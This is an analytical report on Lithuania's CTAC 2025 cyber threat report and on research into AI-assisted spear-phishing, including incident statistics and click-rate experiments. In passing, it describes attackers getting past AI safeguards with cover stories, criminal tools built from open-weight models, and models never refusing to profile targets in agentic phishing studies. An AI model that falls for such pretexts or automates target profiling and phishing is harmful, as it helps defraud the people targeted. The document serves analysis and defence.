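# The July 2026 International Cyber Threat Report from Lithuania: Does AI Make Cyberattacks Faster and More Targeted?

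## What is the report, and what does it say about AI?

On 2 July 2026 Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre (NKSC, from its Lithuanian name) publicised its *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* (the CTAC report) on the cyberattacks of 2025. Lithuanian news outlets passed on its message that artificial intelligence (AI) helps attackers study their targets, write convincing fraudulent emails and exploit software flaws faster. CTAC is the Cyber Threat Analysis Cell, a team of Lithuanian and partner-country analysts in the Regional Cyber Defence Centre (RCDC), the part of the NKSC that issued the report.

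The analysts cover five countries (the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine and the United States) and work from a count of 5,418 incidents. They describe the year's trends, the most active groups and the software flaws that attackers exploited most, and they end with predictions for 2026 and recommendations. They discuss AI in a section of about two pages and briefly in several other sections.

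The July report is easy to confuse with another that Lithuania released five weeks earlier about the same year. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Overview of the Cybersecurity Status in Lithuania* (2026) deals only with Lithuania and covers 2,888 incidents. The public broadcaster LRT covered its release on 26 May in *Lithuania cyber attacks fall overall, but breaches in organisations nearly double* (2026).

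### Who compiled it

The RCDC is a Lithuanian institution that includes foreign analysts. The Regional Cyber Defence Centre's *Report on the description of RCDC CTI service model* describes it as a joint initiative of Lithuania and the United States (CTI is cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods). Experts from Lithuania, the United States, Georgia and Ukraine tried out the CTAC cell during a month in spring, while the partners were still settling the agreement to found the larger RCDC, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reported at the time. The RCDC opened in July 2021. The news site L24 described it as the main platform for practical cooperation with the United States on cyber defence.

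The RCDC's board voted Poland in as the fifth member on 10 October 2022, according to the *CTAC 2022 4th Quarter Report* from the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania (NKSC), and Poland offered experts from its prime minister's office and defence ministry. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence announced a memorandum between the NKSC and the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, through which the Czech Republic joined.

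Partner countries send analysts to the unit in Kaunas, Lithuania, "on a rotational basis", according to the Regional Cyber Defence Centre's *About RCDC*. The analysts work with Lithuanian staff to assess information on breaches, vulnerabilities and threat trends. The team's international makeup varies from year to year, depending on who can come. In 2022, CTAC's first full year, Georgian staff worked 84 days there, and the war kept Ukrainian analysts away until October, according to the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *CTAC 2022 Yearly Report*.

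The partners' contributions to the report on 2025 are uneven. The Czech, Lithuanian, Polish and Ukrainian sections use figures from their countries' own cyber agencies, while the American section's footnotes cite public web pages and an academic paper. Georgia, a partner from the beginning, had a section in the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *CTAC 2023 Yearly Report* but not in this one.

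The partners also plan to expand the centre's work and membership. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reported that the centre's partner council agreed to this on 26 November, with Japan and Finland present as observers. The year was probably 2024, because the centre had been operating for three years. According to the CTAC report, the RCDC will become the International Cyber Threat Analysis Hub. Partners would then also examine software and hardware together and jointly search networks for hidden intruders.

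### The stages of an attack

Most break-ins pass through a few stages. What CTAC's analysts write about AI concerns mainly the early ones.

Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, gathering information on a target before the attack. They read company websites, job adverts and social media to learn who works where and whom they deal with. They also use scanning programs, which contact many internet addresses and record which software answers. According to CTAC's analysts, attackers used AI in 2025 to automate reconnaissance and build profiles of their targets.

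The next stage is initial access, the attacker's first entry into a victim's systems. One way to gain it is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to obtain access or data. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to one person or organisation. CTAC's analysts describe a North Korean spear-phishing campaign aimed at companies that make drones. The hackers advertised attractive jobs and tried to get employees to open a PDF named "job description", which would install malicious software on their computers.

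Attackers also deceive people by telephone. In a series of thefts from customers of Salesforce, a company whose online software stores other firms' customer records, a caller told an IT worker about an urgent problem and asked them to enter an eight-digit code on a Salesforce page. Entering the code gave a doctored copy of a genuine Salesforce tool access to the firm's data. The attackers used the tool to export large amounts of data, then demanded money for not publishing it. The analysts call this method simple and persistent, and their account of it does not involve AI.

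The other way in is through a vulnerability, a security flaw in software. An exploit is the method or code that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. In 2025 attackers concentrated on edge devices, the internet-facing equipment that stands between a network and the rest of the internet. Examples include firewalls and the VPN gateways through which staff log in remotely. CTAC's analysts say AI speeds up vulnerability triage, which means sorting through many known flaws for those worth attacking, and adapting exploits to new targets.

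Once inside, an intruder looks for passwords and a route to more valuable machines. A captured edge device is a good starting point because login details pass through it and it connects to the internal network, often where the owner keeps few logs. The analysts have less to report about AI at this stage. Their nearest example is malware with built-in AI queries, first observed in August 2025. It sends prewritten questions to an AI model through the attacker's control servers and uses the answers to automate certain tasks.

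The attack ends in theft or disruption. Spies copy documents, while ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's data and demand a ransom, or threaten to publish what they have stolen (CTAC counts both as ransomware). The analysts say AI made it easier and quicker to copy data out.

Distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which made up the largest share of CTAC's incidents, skip the earlier stages. Attackers flood a website with traffic so that users cannot reach it, without needing to break into it. This method is favoured by hacktivists, groups that attack for political publicity and sometimes in line with a state's interests.

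### What the analysts found

CTAC's analysts write that AI became "a practical force multiplier" for attackers in 2025, after earlier being more of a theoretical concern. They argue that an attacker without AI has to choose between sending a generic message to many people and spending hours researching a tailored one. If a language model can collect the facts and write the text, a tailored message takes little more work than a generic one, so the attacker can send far more of them. The analysts conclude that AI lowered the cost and increased the scale of personalised attacks for both criminals and state-aligned groups.

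The analysts also stress that the messages now come in many languages. This may matter more in Lithuania than in a large English-speaking country, because few foreign fraudsters could write good Lithuanian and their clumsy grammar used to give them away. The analysts say that at the start of 2025 people could still recognise AI-written messages fairly easily by their errors and unnatural tone, but that this had become much harder by the end of the year. They offer no test or figure for the change. The claim also fits poorly with their remark in the same section that AI had made it easy to remove awkward phrasing and grammatical mistakes from phishing emails.

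The report is most concrete about the tools attackers use. Some criminals built products from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and sold them to other criminals on dark-web forums and Telegram channels. The analysts name WormGPT and KawaiiGPT. KawaiiGPT is free and was available on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It produces phishing emails, ransom notes and basic scripts for stealing data, and the analysts class it as an entry-level model. Other attackers got past the safeguards of mainstream AI services with a cover story, such as being students in a hacking competition.

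Many developers train open models to refuse harmful requests, so the analysts go too far when they write that these models have no safeguards by design. But a user who has a model's parameters can remove that training.

Much of this is second-hand. The footnotes to the AI section cite publications by two companies, Google and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. In its own published figures, CTAC sorts incidents by type, country, sector and attacking group, but not by use of AI. The analysts describe what attackers can do with AI and report that some of them do it, but they do not estimate how many attacks involved it.

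Of the five country sections, only the American one mentions AI. Its analysts write that AI has "significantly increased the sophistication of cyberattacks", and they pass on a warning from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about faked audio and video in fraud. The Ukrainian section describes two phishing operations step by step and gives AI no role in either. The attackers may still have used AI, since a well-written email carries no sign of what wrote it. But the agencies closest to the attacks did not single out AI as a feature of their year in the report.

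The analysts contradict themselves about the main way attackers gain initial access. They name phishing in the summary and the section on phishing, but the exploitation of software flaws in the chapters on trends and vulnerabilities. This matters for judging AI's effect, because writing a persuasive email and adapting an exploit are different tasks, and AI could be much better at one than the other.

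### What the news coverage left out

The three-part claim in the headlines comes from Antanas Aleknavičius, the NKSC's director. The news site Lrytas published his full statement on the morning of 2 July in *Tarptautinė kibernetinių grėsmių ataskaita* (2026) ("International cyber threat report"). He said cyberattacks are becoming faster, more precise and harder to recognise. He also said AI lets attackers gather information about targets more efficiently, create convincing phishing emails and exploit security flaws more rapidly, so criminal groups and state-backed actors can carry out more complex attacks on a larger scale.

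This fairly reflects the summary of the CTAC report, which lists the same three uses of AI. Aleknavičius's third use is a little broader, because he spoke of faster exploitation itself, while the analysts wrote of faster triage and adaptation, which are steps toward an attack.

The news coverage differed in other ways too. *Lithuania warns that AI is making cyberattacks faster and harder to detect* (2026), a shorter English version from the news agency BNS, appeared on LRT less than two hours after the Lrytas article. It does not name Aleknavičius, and it presents his conclusion about more complex and larger attacks as something the report "found". Lrytas wrote that generative AI had already become an everyday tool of cybercriminals, while CTAC's analysts made the weaker claim that attackers were increasingly using it.

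Both articles omit two qualifications that the analysts made. The analysts open their chapter on trends by saying that AI-driven cybercrime was active in 2025, "however, not as much as predicted". This is their first example of how the year differed from 2024, and the turn towards software flaws and edge devices comes later in the list. In the AI section, they write that attackers used AI to make initial access and data theft easier and quicker "rather than to create new types of attacks".

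Both qualifications change the meaning of the news. A reader of the coverage would suppose that AI had met or exceeded expectations as a criminal tool, but the analysts thought it had fallen short. The second qualification matters to network defenders. If AI speeds up familiar steps in an attack, the defences against those steps are still useful, but defenders have less time to act.

The omissions may not have been deliberate. The two articles make the same points in nearly the same order and end with similar advice, which suggests that both outlets worked from one NKSC press release. Aleknavičius's statement includes neither qualification. Lrytas did link to the full report.

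Lithuania's police were also more reserved than the headlines. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's overview in May, they had not yet observed widespread use of AI in crime in 2025, though they saw it increasing. In the foreword, the defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, wrote that AI was changing the threat landscape "faster than we can adapt". The ministry itself forecasts that AI will make attacks faster and more convincing. Police cannot reliably tell whether AI helped to write a fraudulent message, so their observation is weak evidence that criminals seldom use it. But it agrees with CTAC's first qualification and comes from people who investigate actual cases.

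### How CTAC's view of AI changed

CTAC's first yearly report, the 2022 edition, presents AI as a help to defenders. In the foreword, Colonel Romualdas Petkevičius, then the RCDC's director, wrote that organisations used AI and machine learning to detect and prevent attacks. The report's list of abbreviations has no entry for AI.

AI was more prominent a year later, though largely as a subject of general interest. ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, and the 2023 edition opens its chapter on trends with a long paragraph about AI in medical diagnosis, financial prediction and self-driving cars. The paragraph lists algorithmic bias, data privacy and lost jobs as concerns but does not mention cyberattacks.

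At the back of the report on 2023, the analysts predicted that AI-driven attacks would become a greater concern in 2024. They expected AI to be used in phishing, deepfakes and ransomware tailored to particular victims, as well as in malicious software that would adapt in real time to evade protection. Their recommendations included AI-based tools for detecting such attacks.

The report on 2025 describes much of the earlier forecast as having already happened, naming tools and giving a date for the first malicious software that queried an AI model. The boldest part of the forecast, malicious software that acts on its own, is again a prediction, this time for 2026.

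It is unclear which forecast the analysts meant when they wrote "not as much as predicted". It would probably be in a CTAC report on 2024 with predictions for 2025, but searches in English and Lithuanian turn up no such report. The 2025 edition suggests that the team had made a forecast, because it also says DDoS attacks were as active as predicted "at the beginning of the year". But it doesn't cite one, and the analysts may have meant the security industry's predictions in general. Without the original forecast, nobody can tell how much AI-driven crime was expected or how far it fell short.

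## What do the report's 5,418 incidents show?

CTAC's analysts counted 5,418 cyber incidents in 2025, more than 84% of them DDoS attacks or ransomware. The count comes from their own tracking, not from adding up the partner countries' official statistics, which total about 278,000 incidents for four of the five countries.

According to the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania, DDoS attacks made up 44.4% of the incidents in the CTAC report and ransomware 40.1%. Compromises, meaning unauthorised access to a system, made up 14.9%. Leaks accounted for 0.4% and defacements, in which attackers vandalise a web page, for 0.3%. These shares correspond to about 2,410 DDoS attacks, 2,170 ransomware attacks and 810 compromises.

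The total combines ransomware and DDoS attacks, which mostly hit different countries. By the analysts' figures, almost 99% of the ransomware attacks hit the United States, while the hacktivists' DDoS attacks fell mainly on Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. The nearly even split between the two types therefore doesn't reflect the situation in any one country. If the United States were not in the partnership, the count would include almost no ransomware.

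CTAC does not record the use of AI, so a ransomware attack that began with an AI-written email counts the same as one that began with a stolen password. It also has no category for phishing or reconnaissance. The analysts give no total for 2024, so readers cannot tell from their count whether attacks increased, let alone whether AI was the reason.

The analysts also sorted the incidents by the victim's sector:

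| Sector | Attacks in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government | 1,577 |
| Technology | 1,027 |
| Manufacturing | 861 |
| Transportation | 519 |
| Finance | 496 |
| Healthcare | 379 |
| Energy | 352 |
| Chemicals | 75 |
| Water and wastewater | 75 |
| Research | 57 |

These figures add up to exactly 5,418, so every incident falls into one of ten sectors. This is surprising because there is no row for retail, construction, or victims whose sector the analysts could not determine. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a yearly report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists some victims' sectors as "unknown". CTAC's analysts may have put such cases under the nearest heading, which would inflate the counts for broad sectors such as technology.

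### Hacktivist attacks on Ukraine's supporters

Most of the hacktivist attacks came from one pro-Russian group, NoName057(16). CTAC's analysts credit it with 1,577 attacks, eight times as many as Dark Storm Team, which came next with 195. OverFlame had 98, Keymous+ 68 and Z-ALLIANCE 55.

NoName057(16) relies on volunteers who contribute their internet connections to a system called DDoSia. Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks* traces the system back to 2022, early in the war. The group presents its attacks as retaliation. According to Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia*, it called attacks on Lithuania "revenge for Kaliningrad", a Russian territory on Lithuania's border, after EU sanctions were enforced.

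In 2025, attacks by NoName057(16) and its allies followed news about aid to Ukraine. CTAC's analysts write in one chapter that attacks often began one or two days after a country announced support, and in another that the hackers took less than a day to switch targets. The group rarely attacked the United States, and those attacks were mostly superficial.

Few of the attacks did much damage. Boutemeur and colleagues studied hacktivist claims against EU countries from July 2024 to June 2025 and found almost no confirmed outages from NoName057(16), although it was the most active group. About 1.5% of attacks by Keymous+ and another group, Mr Hamza, slowed or disrupted a website. *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025), an academic attempt to rank hacktivists by impact, places NoName057(16) between "Nuisance" and "Information".

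NoName057(16) may achieve its aims even when its attacks leak no data. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, analysed the group's attacks around a speech by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to the Swiss parliament. It found that no data leaked, but wide media coverage gave the group the attention it wanted.

One exception was a DDoS attack on La Poste, the French postal service, which interrupted parcel tracking and online banking just before Christmas 2025. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) called its intensity unprecedented for this kind of attack.

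Rottinger and colleagues also describe Operation Eastwood, in which police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against NoName057(16) from 14 to 17 July 2025 and damaged its infrastructure. They arrested two people, but the group was active again on 23 July. In December the United States and its partners stated that a Russian centre with ties to the Kremlin had founded the group, paid for infrastructure and helped choose its targets. If they are right, much of what CTAC's analysts count as hacktivism is state activity.

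### Counting what attackers announce

Hacktivists want publicity, so they announce their attacks on their own channels. CTAC's analysts say they looked at "confirmed" DDoS attacks from these announcements, but they do not explain how they confirmed them. They also give no minimum length or severity, so a two-minute website outage could count as much as a two-day one.

The analysts knew that hacktivists make false claims. A group called TwoNet claimed to have broken into a water plant's control system, but the system was a honeypot, a decoy that researchers had built to attract attackers. Other hackers claimed to have stolen documents from Lithuania's military academy, but the documents were in public archives. Some groups reused old screenshots as proof of new break-ins. It is unclear how many such claims remain among the roughly 810 compromises.

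Lithuania's official statistics provide a rough check. CTAC's analysts put Lithuania's share of attacks at 11.6% in their passage on DDoS. If they mean 11.6% of all the DDoS attacks they counted, that is about 280 attacks. The NKSC registered only 74 incidents of service disruption in Lithuania that year. This may be because most of the attacks were too minor for anyone to report, or because the NKSC groups several attacks into one incident.

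Independent measurement would help but is difficult. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compares the DDoS targets recorded by different observatories, none of which had a complete view. Some observatories watch for traffic with forged sender addresses, and others run decoy servers that attackers try to misuse. DDoSia's volunteers mostly contact a website directly, so neither method is likely to detect them.

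Ransomware counts have a different bias. Many gangs run leak sites, where they name victims and threaten to publish their data unless they pay. CTAC's analysts do not explain how they counted ransomware, but for the Czech Republic they cite ransomware.live, a website that collects these posts, so leak sites are probably one of their main sources. Gangs can exaggerate in their posts, and a victim that pays quickly may never be listed. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware economy, also describes ransom payments as under-reported because victims may not want to disclose an attack.

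Lithuania again shows how many attacks such a count can miss. CTAC lists only one ransomware attack there in 2025, but the country's data protection inspectorate received 223 notifications of personal data breaches, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Cyber incidents caused 29% of these breaches, and ransomware caused 16% of that group, or about ten. Several notifications may concern the same attack, such as one on a shared supplier, but the gap between the two counts is still large.

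Spies do not announce their work, and Boutemeur and colleagues note that espionage campaigns typically come to light between six months and more than four years later. CTAC's total has no category for espionage, though the analysts describe an increase in espionage.

Researchers who count differently get very different totals. *Threat Landscape 2026*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA (2026), covers the same calendar year as CTAC. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents affecting the EU. Rottinger and colleagues recorded 179 operations against EU targets, 41 of them ransomware. They select politically relevant operations, can count a whole campaign as one operation, and do not count gangs' posts on leak sites.

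ENISA's breakdown resembles CTAC's, with DDoS at 51.3%. This only weakly confirms CTAC's findings, because ENISA also worked mainly from open sources and the two teams probably counted many of the same announcements. But ENISA's data help explain why government leads CTAC's sector table, since DDoS attacks made up 81.8% of the incidents ENISA recorded in public administration.

A type of attack can also account for many incidents but little of the harm. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) reports that organisations in critical sectors told ENISA they regard DDoS as "noise". ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* ranks ransomware as the type of incident with the most impact in the short term.

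### Errors in the arithmetic

Several of the CTAC report's figures contradict each other. The largest discrepancy is in the number of ransomware attacks. The report lists ransomware as 40.1% of the 5,418 incidents, which would be about 2,170 attacks, but the text gives 1,701.

The country figures don't fit the smaller total either. The analysts assign 1,683 ransomware attacks to the United States, 25 to the Czech Republic, 3 to Ukraine and 1 to Lithuania. These add up to 1,712, which is 11 too many even without Poland. The analysts write that five gangs attacked Poland but give no number of attacks. The Czech figure may not belong in this total, since only it has a footnote to an outside website.

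The analysts also write that Poland suffered more ransomware attacks than any other country, including the United States, in the first half of 2025, with about 6% of the world's total. This cannot be true of a dataset in which the United States has 1,683 of 1,701 attacks. The claim may come from a security company that counts attempts blocked on its customers' computers rather than victims.

The figures for individual gangs also differ within the report. Qilin, the most active, has 229 attacks in the ransomware section and 331 in a later table. Akira has 189 and 230, and Clop has 134 and 147. The lower figures appear alongside the low total of 1,701. Perhaps the ransomware section uses an earlier version of the data, or one that covered fewer countries.

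The percentages in the chart of hacktivist targets add up to 102.9%: Ukraine 56%, Poland 20%, Lithuania 14.9%, the United States 8% and the Czech Republic 4%. The text beside it gives 53% for Ukraine, 18.6% for Poland and 11.6% for Lithuania. With 11.6% for Lithuania, the chart would total 99.6%, close enough to 100% for rounded numbers. The previous chart also has 14.9%, as the share of compromises, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

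The report gives 1,577 as both the number of attacks by NoName057(16) and the number of attacks on government. The two sets overlap but cannot be identical, because NoName057(16) also attacks banks and transport companies, and ransomware gangs also attack governments. The match may be a coincidence. If it is a copying error, the NoName057(16) figure is more likely to be wrong, because the sector figures add up to 5,418 only if the government figure is 1,577.

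The ranking of attack types holds despite these problems. Even with 1,701 attacks, ransomware is second to DDoS and outnumbers compromises two to one. But the figures are too unreliable for fine comparisons between gangs or countries, or for use as a baseline to measure change in 2026 until CTAC corrects them.

### Phishing or software flaws?

The analysts attribute initial access mainly to phishing in some chapters and mainly to software flaws in others. Their data cannot resolve this contradiction because the five categories describe what attackers did to a victim, not how they got in.

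The two statements could both be true if attackers try phishing most often but make more of their serious break-ins through software flaws. Evidence from CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers attacks on EU institutions, fits this explanation. Spear-phishing emails made up 31% of the attempts at initial access that CERT-EU saw, but seven of the nine significant incidents it dealt with began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability.

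Boutemeur and colleagues found something similar across the EU. Phishing accounted for about 60% of cases and vulnerabilities for 21.3%, but only 27% of the phishing cases led to a known intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of the vulnerability cases. Known intrusions through phishing therefore made up about 16% of all cases, and those through vulnerabilities about 15%. The outcome of the other phishing cases was unknown, so the true figure for phishing could be higher.

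ENISA's newer figures don't reverse the order. Its 2025 summary gives 60.4% for exploited vulnerabilities, but Hinton points out that this is a share of only the unauthorised-access cases in which ENISA could identify the way in. Those made up 5.2% of all unauthorised-access cases. By his calculation, the figure represents about 103 of 8,257 incidents. He adds that an exploited flaw often leaves traces that investigators can name, while the use of a stolen password is harder to reconstruct. If so, software flaws would be over-represented among the cases with a known way in.

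The Lithuanian ministry's overview instead names account takeover as the main method of intrusion, and reports that the NKSC found more than 106,000 leaked login credentials in 2025. Phishing is one way to steal a password, but the ministry mostly blames human error and infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect saved passwords. An analyst who counts every stolen password as phishing will get a different result from one who does not.

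### National figures for 2025

The CTAC report also reproduces official totals for four of the five countries. It has none for the United States.

| Country | Incidents in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 268,810 | up 141% |
| Ukraine | 5,927 | up 37.4% |
| Lithuania | 2,888 | down 25% |
| Czech Republic | 203 | down, to the lowest in three years |

The table lists 45 times as many incidents for Poland as for Ukraine, a country at war, so the agencies are clearly counting different things.

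Of the 2,888 incidents in Lithuania's total, 2,489 were near misses and only 19 were major. In more than 2,100, criminals used foreign hosting companies' equipment to spread malicious content, so many of the incidents were not break-ins at Lithuanian organisations. The Czech agency's total of 203 is so small that it must leave out most events of this kind. That total fell mainly because DDoS attacks became less frequent, so the decline is a poor measure of how many networks intruders entered.

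Poland's total combines incidents from three national teams, but 97% come from CSIRT NASK, which handles reports from the public and most businesses. Its count rose by 152%, from 103,449 in 2024 to 260,793 in 2025, while the combined count of the government and military teams fell slightly, from about 8,200 to 8,000. The analysts attribute part of Poland's increase to better detection and new systems for monitoring suspicious activity online. AI may also have contributed, but this can't be determined from the total because better monitoring also raises it.

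In Lithuania, recorded phishing and other social engineering fell by almost a third, from 2,288 incidents to 1,551. The 1,551 incidents were 54% of the country's total, not 49% as the CTAC report states. The drop counts against the view that AI caused a flood of phishing in 2025, but it doesn't refute it, because attackers may well have tried more often while fewer attempts became incidents. The NKSC blocked more than 70,000 malicious domains during the year, and its filter stopped malicious activity about 50,000 times a day, nearly five times as often as in 2024. Lithuania also blocked 63% more fraudulent calls.

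Although the national total fell by 986, incidents affecting the information systems of Lithuanian companies and institutions rose from 155 to 280, an increase LRT stressed in its headline. The ministry blames the increase on human factors such as a lack of vigilance among employees. Wider regulation may also have contributed, because the NKSC's oversight grew nearly fivefold in 2025 and more organisations may have had to report incidents. The ministry acknowledges that some incidents still go unreported, so the true number could be higher than 280.

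## Does AI make target research and phishing more effective?

CTAC's incident counts don't show whether AI makes phishing more effective, but researchers have tested this by sending harmless phishing emails to volunteers and employees. In a trial at a German university, about 10% of staff clicked the link in emails that AI had tailored to them, compared with about 4% for generic emails and 24% for emails that a researcher had tailored by hand. AI's clearest advantage is cost, because a language model can tailor an email for a few cents, while a person needs several minutes.

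### From public traces to a personal message

To deceive a particular employee, an attacker needs to know details such as the person's job, current projects and colleagues. Much of this is public, but the attacker still has to find the right pages, tell the target apart from others with the same name, and write a message the person might expect to receive.

A language model can do most of the work of researching a target and writing a phishing message. Software searches the web for the target and downloads the pages it finds. The model picks out the passages about that person and condenses them into a short profile. It then writes a message to match, such as an invitation to a conference in the person's field. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran this whole sequence starting with only an email address.

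AI saves attackers a lot of time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a similar tool and also researched four targets and wrote their emails by hand. The research took a little over 23 minutes per person and the writing another 10. At that speed, one attacker would need about 14 working weeks for 1,000 people. The AI services behind the tool cost about four cents per email. At that price, an attacker no longer has to choose between sending many generic messages and a few tailored ones, which is the point CTAC's analysts make.

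Automated research has gaps, though. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people in the 2024 study. For 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had made the search easier by giving their university and field when they signed up. Without such help, Czybik and colleagues found public information on only 4,010 of 7,741 employees (52%). Many employers publish less about their staff than a university does, so the share could be lower elsewhere.

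Heiding and colleagues report that no model ever refused to look a person up. They suggest that a model's safeguards work less well when it acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a series of steps. Another, simpler explanation is that recruiters and journalists make the same request for honest reasons.

A model can also write directly in the target's language. Lithuanian names change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a template that pastes in names from a list gets them wrong. A letter to a man called Jonas, for example, greets him as "Jonai". *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) argues that fluent translation removes a barrier to international fraud, but the study tested only English prompts. The trials described below took place mainly at American and German institutions. Recorded phishing in Lithuania fell in 2025, so the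 idea that AI has opened the country to foreign fraudsters is plausible but unmeasured.

### The experiment behind the 54% figure

In 2023, AI was still worse than human experts at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 19–28% of recipients clicked on generic emails, 30–44% on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% on emails that people wrote using expert rules for credibility and relevance.

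A year later the gap seemed to have closed. For a 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. Only 12% of the group that received a generic email clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked and sometimes corrected.

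The groups were small. Of the 26 people sent fully automated emails, 14 clicked, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 71%. Some participants may never have seen their email, since only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week.

A bigger weakness is that everyone in the generic group received one email and everyone in the expert group received another. The experts' email offered research assistant positions to students of any subject. The expert group's 54% came from one well-chosen mass email, so the study does not show that AI can match an expert who researches each target.

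The choice of lure may also explain part of the gap between 12% and 54%. The generic email was an old spam message about a research seminar, toned down by the researchers to get past spam filters. An offer of research work is probably more tempting. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, describes a 2017 trial in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli tested eight versions of an email on 7,225 students. The average click rate was 13.3%, but the version with a threat about course registration reached 37.3%.

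Tailoring probably helped somewhat. In the survey after the 2024 experiment, about 40% of responses from the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the generic one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study, published in June 2026. It reports the same click rates, which come from tests of 2024 models.

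Microsoft (2025) brought the figures to a much larger audience. Its *Digital Defense Report* gives a click rate of 54% for phishing emails that AI produced automatically and 12% for ordinary ones. The paragraph's only reference is to the 2024 preprint, which contains the same percentages and the same claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Citing Microsoft and the preprint as separate evidence therefore counts one small experiment twice. Readers could easily take the numbers for Microsoft's own, because the passage does not mention the 101 volunteers and the company says elsewhere in the report that it screens five billion emails a day.

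### What 1,000 messages would earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing costs and earns, and their figures allow a comparison of 1,000 generic emails with 1,000 tailored ones. The calculation is:

expected victims = emails sent × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payment

They had no reliable figure for the last term, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks become sales. They valued labour at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, allowing 15 minutes of work for each generic email and one minute for each automated one. Sending an email costs one cent, and using AI adds four cents.

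| | 1,000 generic emails | 1,000 AI-tailored emails |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 53.8% |
| Expected victims | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| Total cost, by the study's method | $1,378 | $141 |
| Cost per victim, by the study's method | $510 | $11 |
| Total cost if one generic text serves everyone | $11 | $141 |
| Cost per victim in that case | $4 | $11 |

Generic phishing costs about 46 times as much per victim as tailored phishing under the study's method, which counts 15 minutes of work for each generic email. That is unrealistic, because a mass phisher writes one text and sends it to everyone, as the researchers did themselves. If the whole batch takes 15 minutes, generic phishing costs only $4 per victim, which is less than tailored phishing.

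Tailoring is still worthwhile for an attacker with a limited list of addresses. At the study's estimate of $136 per victim, the attacker would earn about $1,580 after costs from the tailored emails and about $360 from the generic ones. An attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses could instead send generic emails to more of them.

These profits do not include the cost of building the tool, which the researchers estimated at 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. At the 2.35% rate, an attacker would have to email about 10,200 people to recover that cost. Criminals who buy a finished tool or adapt a free one would break even sooner.

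The same treatment of labour probably inflates the claim of 50-fold profits. The study's closest matching estimates are $339 an hour for automated emails and $6 an hour for the experts' email. That comparison counts half an hour of work for every copy of the experts' email, although they wrote it only once.

### Older adults and university staff

Heiding and Lermen next recruited 108 older volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written emails, 268 in total. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked the link. The researchers call these people "compromised", although the link only led to a page explaining the study.

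The emails came from templates, not research on each person, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tailoring. The trial shows that some older people fall for AI-written phishing. It had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so these people might have fallen for those just as often. The volunteers knew they had joined a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

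Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial with proper comparison groups, as part of a German university's regular phishing training. They used two generic emails, a human-written password reset and an AI-written invitation to a staff survey. A senior researcher also wrote individual emails for 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

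| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

AI made no clear difference to how well generic phishing emails worked. Tailored emails worked better, and AI produced one in about 45 seconds for about three cents.

Among people with public information, AI-tailored emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks per email as generic ones. The researchers describe the effect as almost a tripling, which overstates it because only people with public information could receive a tailored email, while most of those who got a generic one had none. People whose work is visible online may open more messages from strangers. The 1.8 figure instead uses the roughly 600 people with public information who got generic emails, whose click rates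 averaged nearly 6%. This comparison is fairer but less precise, because it rests on fewer people.

The human researcher did better than AI, which contradicts the tie in the 2024 study. The later result is more informative for this comparison because the researcher and the models had the same kind of information about each target and used the same invented senders. The human rate was clearly higher, even allowing for the small group.

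AI might do better today. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own hardware to imitate a criminal who wants to leave no trace with an AI company. In an informal test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The staff had also received a warning about phishing before the first emails arrived, which probably lowered all the click rates.

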